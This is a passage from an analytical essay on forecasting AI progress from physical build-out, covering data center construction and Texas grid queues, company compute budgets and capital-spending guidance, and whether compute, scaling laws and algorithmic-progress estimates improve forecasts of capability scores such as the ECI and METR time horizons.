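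Few forecasts that look further ahead have reached their target dates. Epoch AI expected the first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to open in March 2026 and the whole site to be finished in September 2027. The first building opened on 16 April. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts completion in the second quarter of 2028, after Microsoft redesigned most of the site. Even that estimate assumes an average build time of two years for the remaining buildings.

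### Why grid queues are poor forecasts

By August 2026, large electricity users had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, for connections totalling 474 gigawatts. That is more than five times the grid's record demand and about 23 times the combined facility power of all 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that much of this load would never come to Texas.

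A request costs little compared with a data center, so a developer who doesn't know which location will get power first has good reason to apply in several. Many applicants also lack a customer or financing. If each project had filed three requests, and half the projects went ahead, 474 gigawatts of requests would lead to 79 gigawatts of construction. The queue contains information about demand, but to use it a forecaster has to know how many requests are duplicates and what share of projects go ahead. A Texas law passed in 2025 should help, because applicants must now prove they control a site, disclose duplicate requests within the state and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need.

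Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. Epoch AI includes a site in its forecasts only if construction has begun and the site has a good chance of completion. This makes the forecasts more reliable than a count of announcements but limits most of them to the next two or three years.

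### Capacity and electricity use

Epoch AI estimates that data centers use 60% to 80% of their full capacity on average, so the 20.4 gigawatts of facility power in its database would amount to roughly 107 to 143 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.

The International Energy Agency has forecast electricity use for all data centers, including those that do no AI work. In January 2024 its central projection for 2026 was just over 800 terawatt-hours. Without cryptocurrency mining, the projection was about 640, up from 350 in 2022. Steady growth from 350 to 640 would have meant about 475 terawatt-hours in 2024. In April 2025 the agency estimated that data centers had used 415 in 2024, about 12% less. It also projected 945 for 2030, which implies about 545 for 2026 if growth is steady, or 15% below the earlier projection. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the error, because the 2024 figure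 is itself an estimate and the agency may have changed what it counts.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulators to audit every data center waiting for a grid connection, and to approve no more connections until they had finished. Abbott called this a pause on all new data centers, but ERCOT could stop only grid requests of at least 75 megawatts, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Smaller sites and those with their own power plants were exempt. On 21 September Abbott closed much of this gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. His directive set no end date, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026).

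The agency resumed normal permit reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings, and soon approved an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX project. The pause on grid connections appears to remain in force until ERCOT completes its audit. ERCOT plans to finish by 10 December and present the results a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). A longer pause may follow Abbott's defeat in the 3 November election. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January and has promised to keep projects paused until the legislature passes stricter laws, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

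The order had little immediate effect on computing capacity because it paused approvals and let construction continue at sites such as Abilene. If a project takes two years from approval to operation, a four-month pause in late 2026 mainly reduces the capacity that opens in late 2028. A forecaster could not have predicted the order from satellite images in July, but could revise estimates for 2028 as soon as Abbott acted. Officials warned in August that the pause could also affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026).

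### What construction adds to a forecast

Forecasters can see the buildings but often don't know who is using the accelerators inside or how many are running. Companies could supply much of this information. In Texas, ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their energy and water use, noise levels and locations. By 3 December, the developers of only six had indicated they might agree. ERCOT then offered to publish the county instead of the exact location.

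Finished data centers last for many years, and most sites with several buildings under construction open, though a few months late. Together, these sites give a useful forecast of capacity one to two years ahead. Beyond that, most capacity consists of plans that a company or government can still change.

A data center's power capacity predicts its compute well once forecasters know which chips it will use, provided there are enough accelerators to fill the buildings. For sites still under construction, forecasters have to guess which chips will be available when the sites open. Epoch AI expects the Wisconsin site's IT power to grow sixfold by 2028 but its compute to grow tenfold, because it assumes the later buildings will use more efficient accelerators.

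Forecasts based on construction data were clearly more accurate than assuming no change. The four sites for which Epoch AI gives dated capacities had a total of about 1 gigawatt when it made its forecasts, so a forecast of no growth would have been 2.2 gigawatts too low in July. Epoch AI's forecast was about 0.9 gigawatts too high, which gives a skill of 0.6. An extrapolated trend would be harder to beat, but a new site has no past growth to extrapolate. The industry as a whole does, but too few forecasts have known outcomes to tell whether counting construction sites is more accurate than extrapolating the industry's growth.

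## Compute budgets: a slow component that people can revise

Most of the AI data centers that could open in 2028 or later exist only as plans, so a forecaster looking that far ahead has to estimate how much companies will spend. Budgets are fairly persistent from year to year, and contracts commit some companies to large payments until 2030 and beyond. But managers base budgets partly on how fast they expect AI to progress, and they can cut spending within months.

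### Contracts, guidance and plans

Announcements of AI spending mix money that a company must pay with money that it only hopes to spend.

| Kind of budget | Example | How long it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a minimum payment | Anthropic and Google, at least $114.5 billion | Until July 2033, unless Google commits a serious breach |
| Contract with an early exit | Anthropic and SpaceXAI, up to $120.5 billion | Until about June 2027, though it could run into 2029 |
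| Annual guidance | Alphabet, $195–205 billion for 2026 | Not at all, and Alphabet can revise it every quarter |
| Long-range plan | OpenAI, about $750 billion by 2030 | Not at all |

The Google contract is a take-or-pay agreement, in which the buyer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Its terms are public because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to describe them to investors before selling shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the main agreements and Anthropic's rights to leave them. The headline total of the SpaceXAI contract is misleading because Anthropic can leave early. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has the full capacity, which it expects in December 2026, but from the end of March 2027 it can leave on 90 days' notice. It is therefore committed to only about $22 billion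 of the payments from December onwards.

Anthropic's commitments to suppliers total $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If that includes the first year's payments, the commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030 and about $30 billion a year from then until 2045, so they are most informative about the next four years. About a quarter of the total, $213.8 billion, is less certain because it carries conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

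The trend in spending can give a forecaster the same information as contracts. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 3.8 times as much. Another year of the same growth would bring spending to an annual rate of about $69 billion in the first half of 2027, close to the $70.7 billion it owes for the year centred on that period. Payments and accounting expenses don't match exactly, so the agreement is partly luck. The contracts still matter because they make it harder for spending to fall below the trend.

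They do little to stop a company's compute budget from rising. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which turned a profit into an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A single company can raise its budget this quickly by renting accelerators that already exist, but the whole industry can't, because each accelerator one company rents is unavailable to the others.

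Much less is public about OpenAI. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a count by an investor news service, puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion but finds no cancellation terms for most of them.

Companies can also let options lapse. Microsoft turned down the chance to more than double its contract with the cloud company Nscale at a site in Texas, a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Insider's *FT* (2026), a Russian report on a Financial Times story. Yet Microsoft's commitments to smaller cloud companies rose from $60 billion to $80 billion in a year, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей*. A cancelled deal is therefore weak evidence that a company is spending less overall.

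Even a take-or-pay contract is reliable only if the buyer can pay. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic can't easily leave its suppliers, although its own customers can leave at any time. According to figures thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. That would cover the first year's commitments nearly twice, but only a little over one year at the later rate.

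### How well companies predict their own spending

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft buy much of the world's AI equipment. They give investors rough guidance on their future capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. The table compares that guidance with actual spending, in billions of dollars. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' earnings statements, and most of the 2026 figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

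| Company and year | First guidance | October guidance | Actual | Error of first guidance | Error of repeating last year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2024 | no figure | about 51 | 52.5 | – | – |
| Amazon 2024 | no figure | about 75 | 77.7 | – | – |
| Meta 2024 | 30–37 | 38–40 | 39.2 | −15% | −37% |
| Microsoft 2024 | no figure | no figure | 75.6 | – | – |
| Alphabet 2025 | 75 | 91–93 | 91.4 | −18% | −7% |
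| Amazon 2025 | about 105 | about 125 | 128.3 | −18% | −2% |
| Meta 2025 | 60–65 | 70–72 | 72.2 | −13% | −24% |
| Microsoft 2025 | no figure | no figure | 118.0 | – | – |
| Alphabet 2026 | 175–185 | 195–205 | not yet known | −10% | −20% |
| Amazon 2026 | 200 | 220 | not yet known | −9% | −4% |
| Meta 2026 | 115–135 | 135–145 | not yet known | −11% | −5% |
| Microsoft 2026 | 190 (April) | 170 | not yet known | – | – |

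The errors use the midpoint of each range, and those for 2026 treat the October guidance as the outcome. Amazon's first figure for 2025 is four times its spending in the last quarter of 2024, which the company called representative. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its totals for 2024 and 2025 are sums of quarterly figures.

Guidance was far better than assuming no change, which would have been 39% too low on average in the four cases with a known error. But it was hardly better than assuming that last year's growth rate would repeat. Over all seven cases, the average error was about 13% for guidance and 14% for the repeated growth rate. By October, companies usually knew the year's total to within a few percent, but by then they had spent most of it.

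All seven first forecasts were too low, so a forecaster can correct them much as MicroDuet corrects a weather model. In the four completed cases, actual spending exceeded the first guidance by 19% on average. Adding 19% to the first guidance for 2026 gives totals 6% to 8% above the October figures, whereas the uncorrected totals are 9% to 11% below them. The method would fail in a downturn, because the correction comes entirely from a boom.

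The 2026 totals could still change a good deal. Amazon had spent $175.7 billion by the end of September, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). It would finish the year near $220 billion only if its spending fell from $76 billion in the third quarter to about $44 billion in the fourth. Another quarter like the third would bring its total to about $250 billion. Alphabet and Meta, by contrast, would have to increase their spending sharply to reach even the bottom of their ranges.

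Microsoft's apparent cut to its spending forecast is mostly an accounting change. The forecast fell from $190 billion in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026), to $175 billion in July because Microsoft changed how it accounts for leases, as CFO Dive explains. The later cut to $170 billion was real, and Microsoft blamed other companies for delivering capacity late. It had expected to spend $50 billion between July and September 2026, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026), but spent $45.2 billion. A year earlier, it had predicted $30 billion for the same quarter and spent $34.9 billion, as Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported. A company can therefore underspend because construction is late, even if it is as optimistic about AI as before.

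None of this tests forecasts more than a year ahead. For 2027, Amazon has promised only to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet to increase spending "significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely, and Bank of America's estimate goes up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

### OpenAI's plan to 2030

OpenAI's long-range plan has changed much more than the annual guidance of the large companies. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July it had raised this to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026).

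In September the Financial Times reported a still higher figure, $856 billion, from a presentation that OpenAI had also prepared in July, so it may not be a further increase. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the presentation counted "computing power and infrastructure", while the February figure was for compute alone. The plan therefore grew by between 25% and 43% in five months, and part of that range may come from differences in what the figures include.

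In October, OpenAI cut the target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). Its annualized revenue stayed near $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. Those revenue figures come from the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost of a strongly sceptical article. The Journal still put OpenAI's compute bill at around $750 billion through the end of the decade, so there is no sign yet that OpenAI has lowered its spending plan. Two months of flat revenue is too short a period to show whether it will keep to that plan.

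Most of the money has yet to come in. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), and the July presentation projected $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew by the same percentage each year, it would total about $846 billion over 2027–2030. If it were a third lower throughout, OpenAI would have $282 billion less to spend. It expected to burn $278 billion of cash over 2026–2030, so the shortfall would roughly double the outside money it needed unless it bought less compute.

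### How a budget divides among uses

AI companies use compute to serve customers, run experiments, and train the models they release. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and doesn't publish the split, but Tom's Hardware estimated it from the company's accounts.

| Use of Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
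| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Total spending grew 3.8-fold, while the part spent on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold. A forecaster who knew the total exactly but assumed that this part's share stayed constant would have underestimated it by more than a fifth.

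Training released models accounts for only part of a company's compute budget. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. Suppose a company spends two-thirds of its compute on research and development, and between 5% and 30% of that on its largest training run. That run would then use 3% to 20% of the total budget. The budget alone therefore leaves a sixfold range for the compute behind any one model, before accounting for differences in how efficiently the company uses it.

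The totals for the large technology companies are an even rougher guide to compute spending. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald counts for Amazon in the third quarter, and the rest went to warehouses and other parts of the business. Much of the cloud spending also serves outside customers, including Anthropic, so adding Amazon's capital spending to Anthropic's compute bill would count some of the same accelerators twice.

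### Do budgets only repeat what people already expect?

*OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出* (秦, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI describes its business as a flywheel, where more compute produces better models, better models bring in more revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Managers and investors approve large budgets because they expect rapid progress, so a forecaster who predicts rapid progress from those budgets may just be repeating their opinion.

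Suppose, as an invented example, that compute explains half of the variation in some measure of AI progress, and that public expectations explain 80% of the variation in compute budgets. A forecaster who already accounts for those expectations learns something new only from the other 20%. If compute has the same effect whatever the reason for buying it, that new information explains only 10% of the variation in progress.

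But budgets have effects of their own, since a company that buys accelerators because of a mistaken forecast still has them. Managers may also know things that outsiders don't, such as how well an unreleased model performs.

In El Niño, winds and sea temperatures also reinforce each other, yet forecasters can predict it months ahead, so feedback alone doesn't make a system unpredictable. Feedback makes persistence more important, because a forecaster can start from the slow part of the loop and work out how the rest will respond. In the Pacific the slow part is the heat below the surface, and in AI it would be the existing factories, buildings and contracts.

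The AI boom has been using up large technology companies' spare cash, much as an El Niño uses up the heat stored in the ocean. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies took in $498 billion from their operations and spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment. In the same months of 2025, they had $144.3 billion left over. Jin's equations describe how fast the ocean loses heat, but no equation determines when the companies must stop spending, because they can borrow. Together with Oracle, they sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Lenders' willingness to buy those bonds depends on the same expectations about AI.

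The physical laws that govern the Pacific also stay the same from one event to the next, whereas companies can suddenly change their rules, for example by deciding to borrow for investments they used to fund from profits. Forecasters have observed a few dozen El Niños, so they can test a method on events that weren't used to design it, but there has been only one AI investment boom on this scale, and it hasn't ended.

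Unlike the ocean, compute budgets also respond to forecasts about them. The four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results, including their spending plans, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Forecasts of overspending can help prevent the spending if they make money harder to raise. Forecasts of rapid progress can attract money that helps make them true, or they can lead to calls for restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that companies should slow the improvement of their models. Budgets can still be forecast, but because of such reactions, a relationship between forecasts and budgets that held in 2025 may not hold in 2028.

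### How quickly a boom can reverse

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s shows how wrong a forecast based on budgets can be. American telephone and internet companies spent close to $120 billion on capital projects in 2000 and about $60 billion in 2003, according to their trade association, USTelecom. A forecast of no change, made in 2000, would have been about twice the actual amount for 2003. A forecast of 20% annual growth would have been about $207 billion, more than three times the actual amount.

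Many of those investments were based on a mistaken claim, repeated by companies and analysts, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found in 1998 that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic nearly two thousand times, rather than eight. Because many companies had relied on the same wrong figure, the large number of them with ambitious plans was poor evidence of future demand.

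Contracts gave less protection than they seemed to. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network companies, went bankrupt in 2002, and American bankruptcy law lets a company abandon many of its contracts. Traffic still kept growing quickly, because the cables already in the ground had plenty of unused capacity.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are much more profitable than most telecoms companies were, so they can better afford a mistake. But accelerators lose value faster than optical fibre. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, whereas cables from the 1990s could carry traffic for decades.

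Suppose the four companies halve their spending in 2027, and everything they buy lasts exactly six years. They will have spent roughly $1.8 trillion from 2021 to 2026 if this year's total comes to $730 billion. In 2027 they would add $365 billion of equipment and retire what they bought in 2021, which cost about $125 billion. Measured by purchase price, their stock of equipment would still grow by 13%, compared with more than half in 2026. A forecast that capacity would not shrink would be right, but a forecast of continued rapid growth would be badly wrong within a year.

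### Budgets and the four questions

Forecasters know the current spending of the four public companies to within a few percent each quarter. They know much less about private companies. In late September investors heard that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, but it turned out to be about $50 billion, a difference attributed to how OpenAI counted its partners' sales.

Annual compute budgets change slowly enough to forecast the next year's spending, especially after correcting for companies' habit of issuing guidance that is too low. Contracts extend that range to about 2030 for companies that can pay. Long-range plans are much weaker evidence, since OpenAI had no obligation to follow its own plan and raised it by at least a quarter in five months.

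Budgets strongly influence how much equipment companies order, although shortages and late construction limit what they can buy. Budgets are only weakly connected to any particular model. For the largest companies, the first spending guidance has so far been about as accurate a forecast as assuming that last year's growth will repeat. Budgets would be most useful when that trend breaks, but managers' plans in 2000 gave little warning of a turning point.

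## From compute to capability: whether knowing the build-out improves AI forecasts

Anyone who follows factories, data centers and budgets can estimate how much compute AI companies will have over the next year or two. Those estimates improve forecasts of capability, meaning how well AI models perform, only if compute explains something that extrapolating the past trend in capability misses. More compute tends to produce better models, but the biggest recent change in the pace of progress, in 2024, coincided with new training methods. No compute-based forecast has a long enough record to show that it beats a simple trend.

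### The trend to beat

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

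The table shows how well a simple trend would have done. Each forecast is a straight line through two record-setting scores, extended to the date of a later record.

| Forecast date | Start of the line | Points a year | Target date | Trend forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | March 2023 | 3.0 | August 2025 | 133.4 | 150.0 |
| August 2025 | September 2024 | 14.8 | June 2026 | 162.4 | 162.5 |

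The first forecast was nearly 17 points too low because progress sped up soon after it was made. The second was almost exactly right, though hindsight helped in choosing where to start the line. A line starting in March 2023 would have given 158.3, about four points too low. Extending a trend is very hard to beat while the trend holds, so the test of compute data is whether it helps predict when the trend will break.

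METR, which tests AI models, uses a different measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite a doubling time of seven months for 2019–2025. More recent estimates are nearer four months, the figure shown on the data dashboard Globaia. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by 35 and the faster one by 512, so forecasters who disagree only about which trend to extend can differ by a factor of almost 15.

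Departures from these trends are also hard to detect. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so few tasks remained to establish its upper limit. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

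The ECI has changed too. Epoch AI introduced a new statistical method on 4 November 2026, according to its *Publications*. Globaia now shows a best score of 174 and a score of 122 for GPT-4, which had 126 in Epoch AI's earlier table. Anyone checking an old forecast against a new score has to allow for this change.

### What more compute does to a model

In the early 2020s researchers found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its training compute grows. The formulas for this trend are called scaling laws. The philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that each halving of the remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. By that rule, ten times the compute reduces the error by only 11%. A small reduction in error can accompany a large gain on a benchmark, so scaling laws alone can't predict what a model will be able to do.

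The best way to isolate the effect of compute is to compare models of different sizes that one company trained with the same method. Shukla similarly separated the ocean's influence from the atmosphere's by changing one and holding the other fixed.

Whitfill and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. When they plotted task length against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to straight lines over about a 10,000-fold range of compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each group, and for 95% after they adjusted for models with too little training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute corresponded to tasks about 2.8 times as long.

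They don't consider this decisive. It comes from only two model families, they inferred many of the task lengths from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten slightly at the top.

The ECI scores of the Llama 3.1 models also flatten. Meta trained all three on the same text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model).

| Llama 3.1 model | ECI score | Compute relative to the smallest | Gain per tenfold increase in compute |
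|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 115.4 | 1 | – |
| 70 billion | 125.5 | 8.8 | 10.8 points |
| 405 billion | 129.0 | 51 | 4.6 points |

Over the whole range, scores rise by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. They have errors of several points, so the apparent flattening may not be real.

### How GPT-5 beat a larger training run

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a model improving without more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 came out five months after GPT-4.5 and scored 150.0 on the ECI, compared with 137.6 for the earlier model. A forecaster who knew only the sizes of the two runs would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

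The explanation lies in how companies divide compute between two stages of training. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text (pre-training), then practises particular kinds of task (post-training). Until 2024, most companies used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason, which made additional post-training far more valuable. In Epoch AI's rough example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

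OpenAI could also have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and competitors were catching up. If each generation had continued to use about 100 times as much compute as the last, GPT-5's pre-training would have needed around 10²⁷ calculations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

GPT-5 was not the only such case. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 21 points higher than GPT-4. At the Llama rate of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, tripling the compute would account for only about 4 of those points.

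This is strong evidence against relying on the size of the final training run. It is weaker evidence against relying on compute in general, because the experiments that made GPT-5's final run so efficient also required compute. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the best ECI score began rising 90% faster. That roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. So capability sped up just as growth in chip sales slowed. Chips sold in 2023 would have been running by 2024, so the surge could have had a delayed effect on capability, but a single episode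 can't establish that.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance. Researchers often combine it with physical compute in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a company uses four times as much compute as last year, and better methods make each calculation three times as productive, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Multiplying these gains assumes that a better algorithm saves the same percentage of compute in a small run as in a large one.

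*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a revised essay from February 2026, compares three similar estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues based their estimate on the falling price of using openly available models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered an informed guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate from benchmark scores. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives much higher figures. It tracks the smallest amount of training compute that any model has needed to match an existing capability.

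| Estimate | Annual gain in efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2.8-fold | Compute needed for a given performance |
| Gundlach and colleagues, in the same essay | about 3-fold | Prices of open models |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) | Task length |
| Amodei, in the same essay | about 4-fold | Informed guess |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 5-fold (1 to 10) | Combined benchmark scores |
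| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Compute needed to catch up |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which are much wider than the agreement among the central estimates might suggest. One reason is that small errors in the assumed effect of compute have a large effect on the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses an equation of the form

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b rises as algorithms improve. Each year's gain in efficiency is then e to the power (rise in b)/k. With the paper's values for Meta's first LLaMA models, a rise of 0.30 and k of 0.18, the gain is 5.3-fold. If k were 0.12, the same rise in b would imply a 12-fold gain.

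MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A company trying to match a model can copy published methods and train on the older model's answers, advantages the original developer lacked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also objected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Later models could match them with far less compute even if the most efficient methods had improved slowly. A figure near the lower estimates is more relevant for forecasting the best available model.

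The assumption that compute and algorithms multiply may also be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many past innovations and found that most gave small efficiency gains that were about the same at every scale. Together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain, roughly 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Much of the rest came from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

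Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small run and cuts it by 95% for a run 10,000 times larger. A company that adopts the method and then keeps building larger models will appear to make algorithmic progress every year, as the method's advantage grows from twofold to twentyfold, even if the company invents nothing more. The advantage will stop growing if the company's compute does. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how researchers can mistake this pattern for a steady flow of new ideas.

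A University of Chicago team reviewed past research in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and reached a related conclusion, that the most important advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. Both findings imply that compute matters more than the size of the final training run suggests, and that efficiency gains measured during a boom might not continue at the same rate after it ends.

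### Why past data can't settle the question

Suppose compute has grown fourfold a year and a capability score has risen by 14 points a year, both at constant rates. One forecaster attributes the whole rise to compute, which works out to 23 points per tenfold increase. Another assumes 8 points per tenfold increase, as in the Llama models, and attributes the other 9 points a year to better algorithms. The two explanations fit the past equally well.

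If compute growth then slows to twofold a year, the first forecaster expects 7 points a year and the second nearly 12. After three years their forecasts differ by 14 points, about a year's progress on the present trend. More years of steady growth wouldn't show which forecaster was right.

El Niño's effects are easier to study than those of compute because the Pacific has warmed and cooled dozens of times, so other influences on the weather tend to average out. The compute available to leading AI companies has grown almost without interruption, and their methods, data and staff have improved at the same time.

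Comparing companies helps only a little. Chinese developers face export controls on advanced chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Yet Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on the ECI in July 2026, only about four months after an American model first passed that level. That could mean compute matters less than people think, or that catching up takes much less compute than leading. Comparing companies can also make compute look more important than it is, if the companies with the most compute also hire the best researchers.

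A long slowdown in compute would be the most informative test. If the spending boom ended and capability kept rising at the same rate, the first forecaster would be wrong.

### A three-year example

The table compares two rates of compute growth and two rates of algorithmic progress over three years, assuming that the two multiply.

| Annual growth of compute | Annual algorithmic progress | Growth of effective compute over three years | Orders of magnitude |
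|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 1,728-fold | 3.2 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 216-fold | 2.3 |
| 4-fold | 10-fold | 64,000-fold | 4.8 |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 8,000-fold | 3.9 |

Over three years, slowing the growth of compute from fourfold to twofold a year reduces effective compute by 0.9 orders of magnitude, and slowing algorithmic progress from tenfold to threefold a year reduces it by 1.6. If each rate is equally likely to be high or low, and the two are independent, compute accounts for a quarter of the variance in effective compute. A forecaster who knew the growth of compute exactly would therefore have a skill of only 0.25. In practice nobody knows it exactly three years ahead, and capability doesn't depend on effective compute alone.

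The result changes if slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute. In their appendix, they use an estimate for OpenAI that a 1% rise in total research input eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 0.95%. If compute were the only research input, the same slowdown would remove about 1.8 orders of magnitude in all, slightly more than the uncertainty about algorithms. If researchers' labour made up two-thirds of the input and kept growing at the same rate, the loss would be about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

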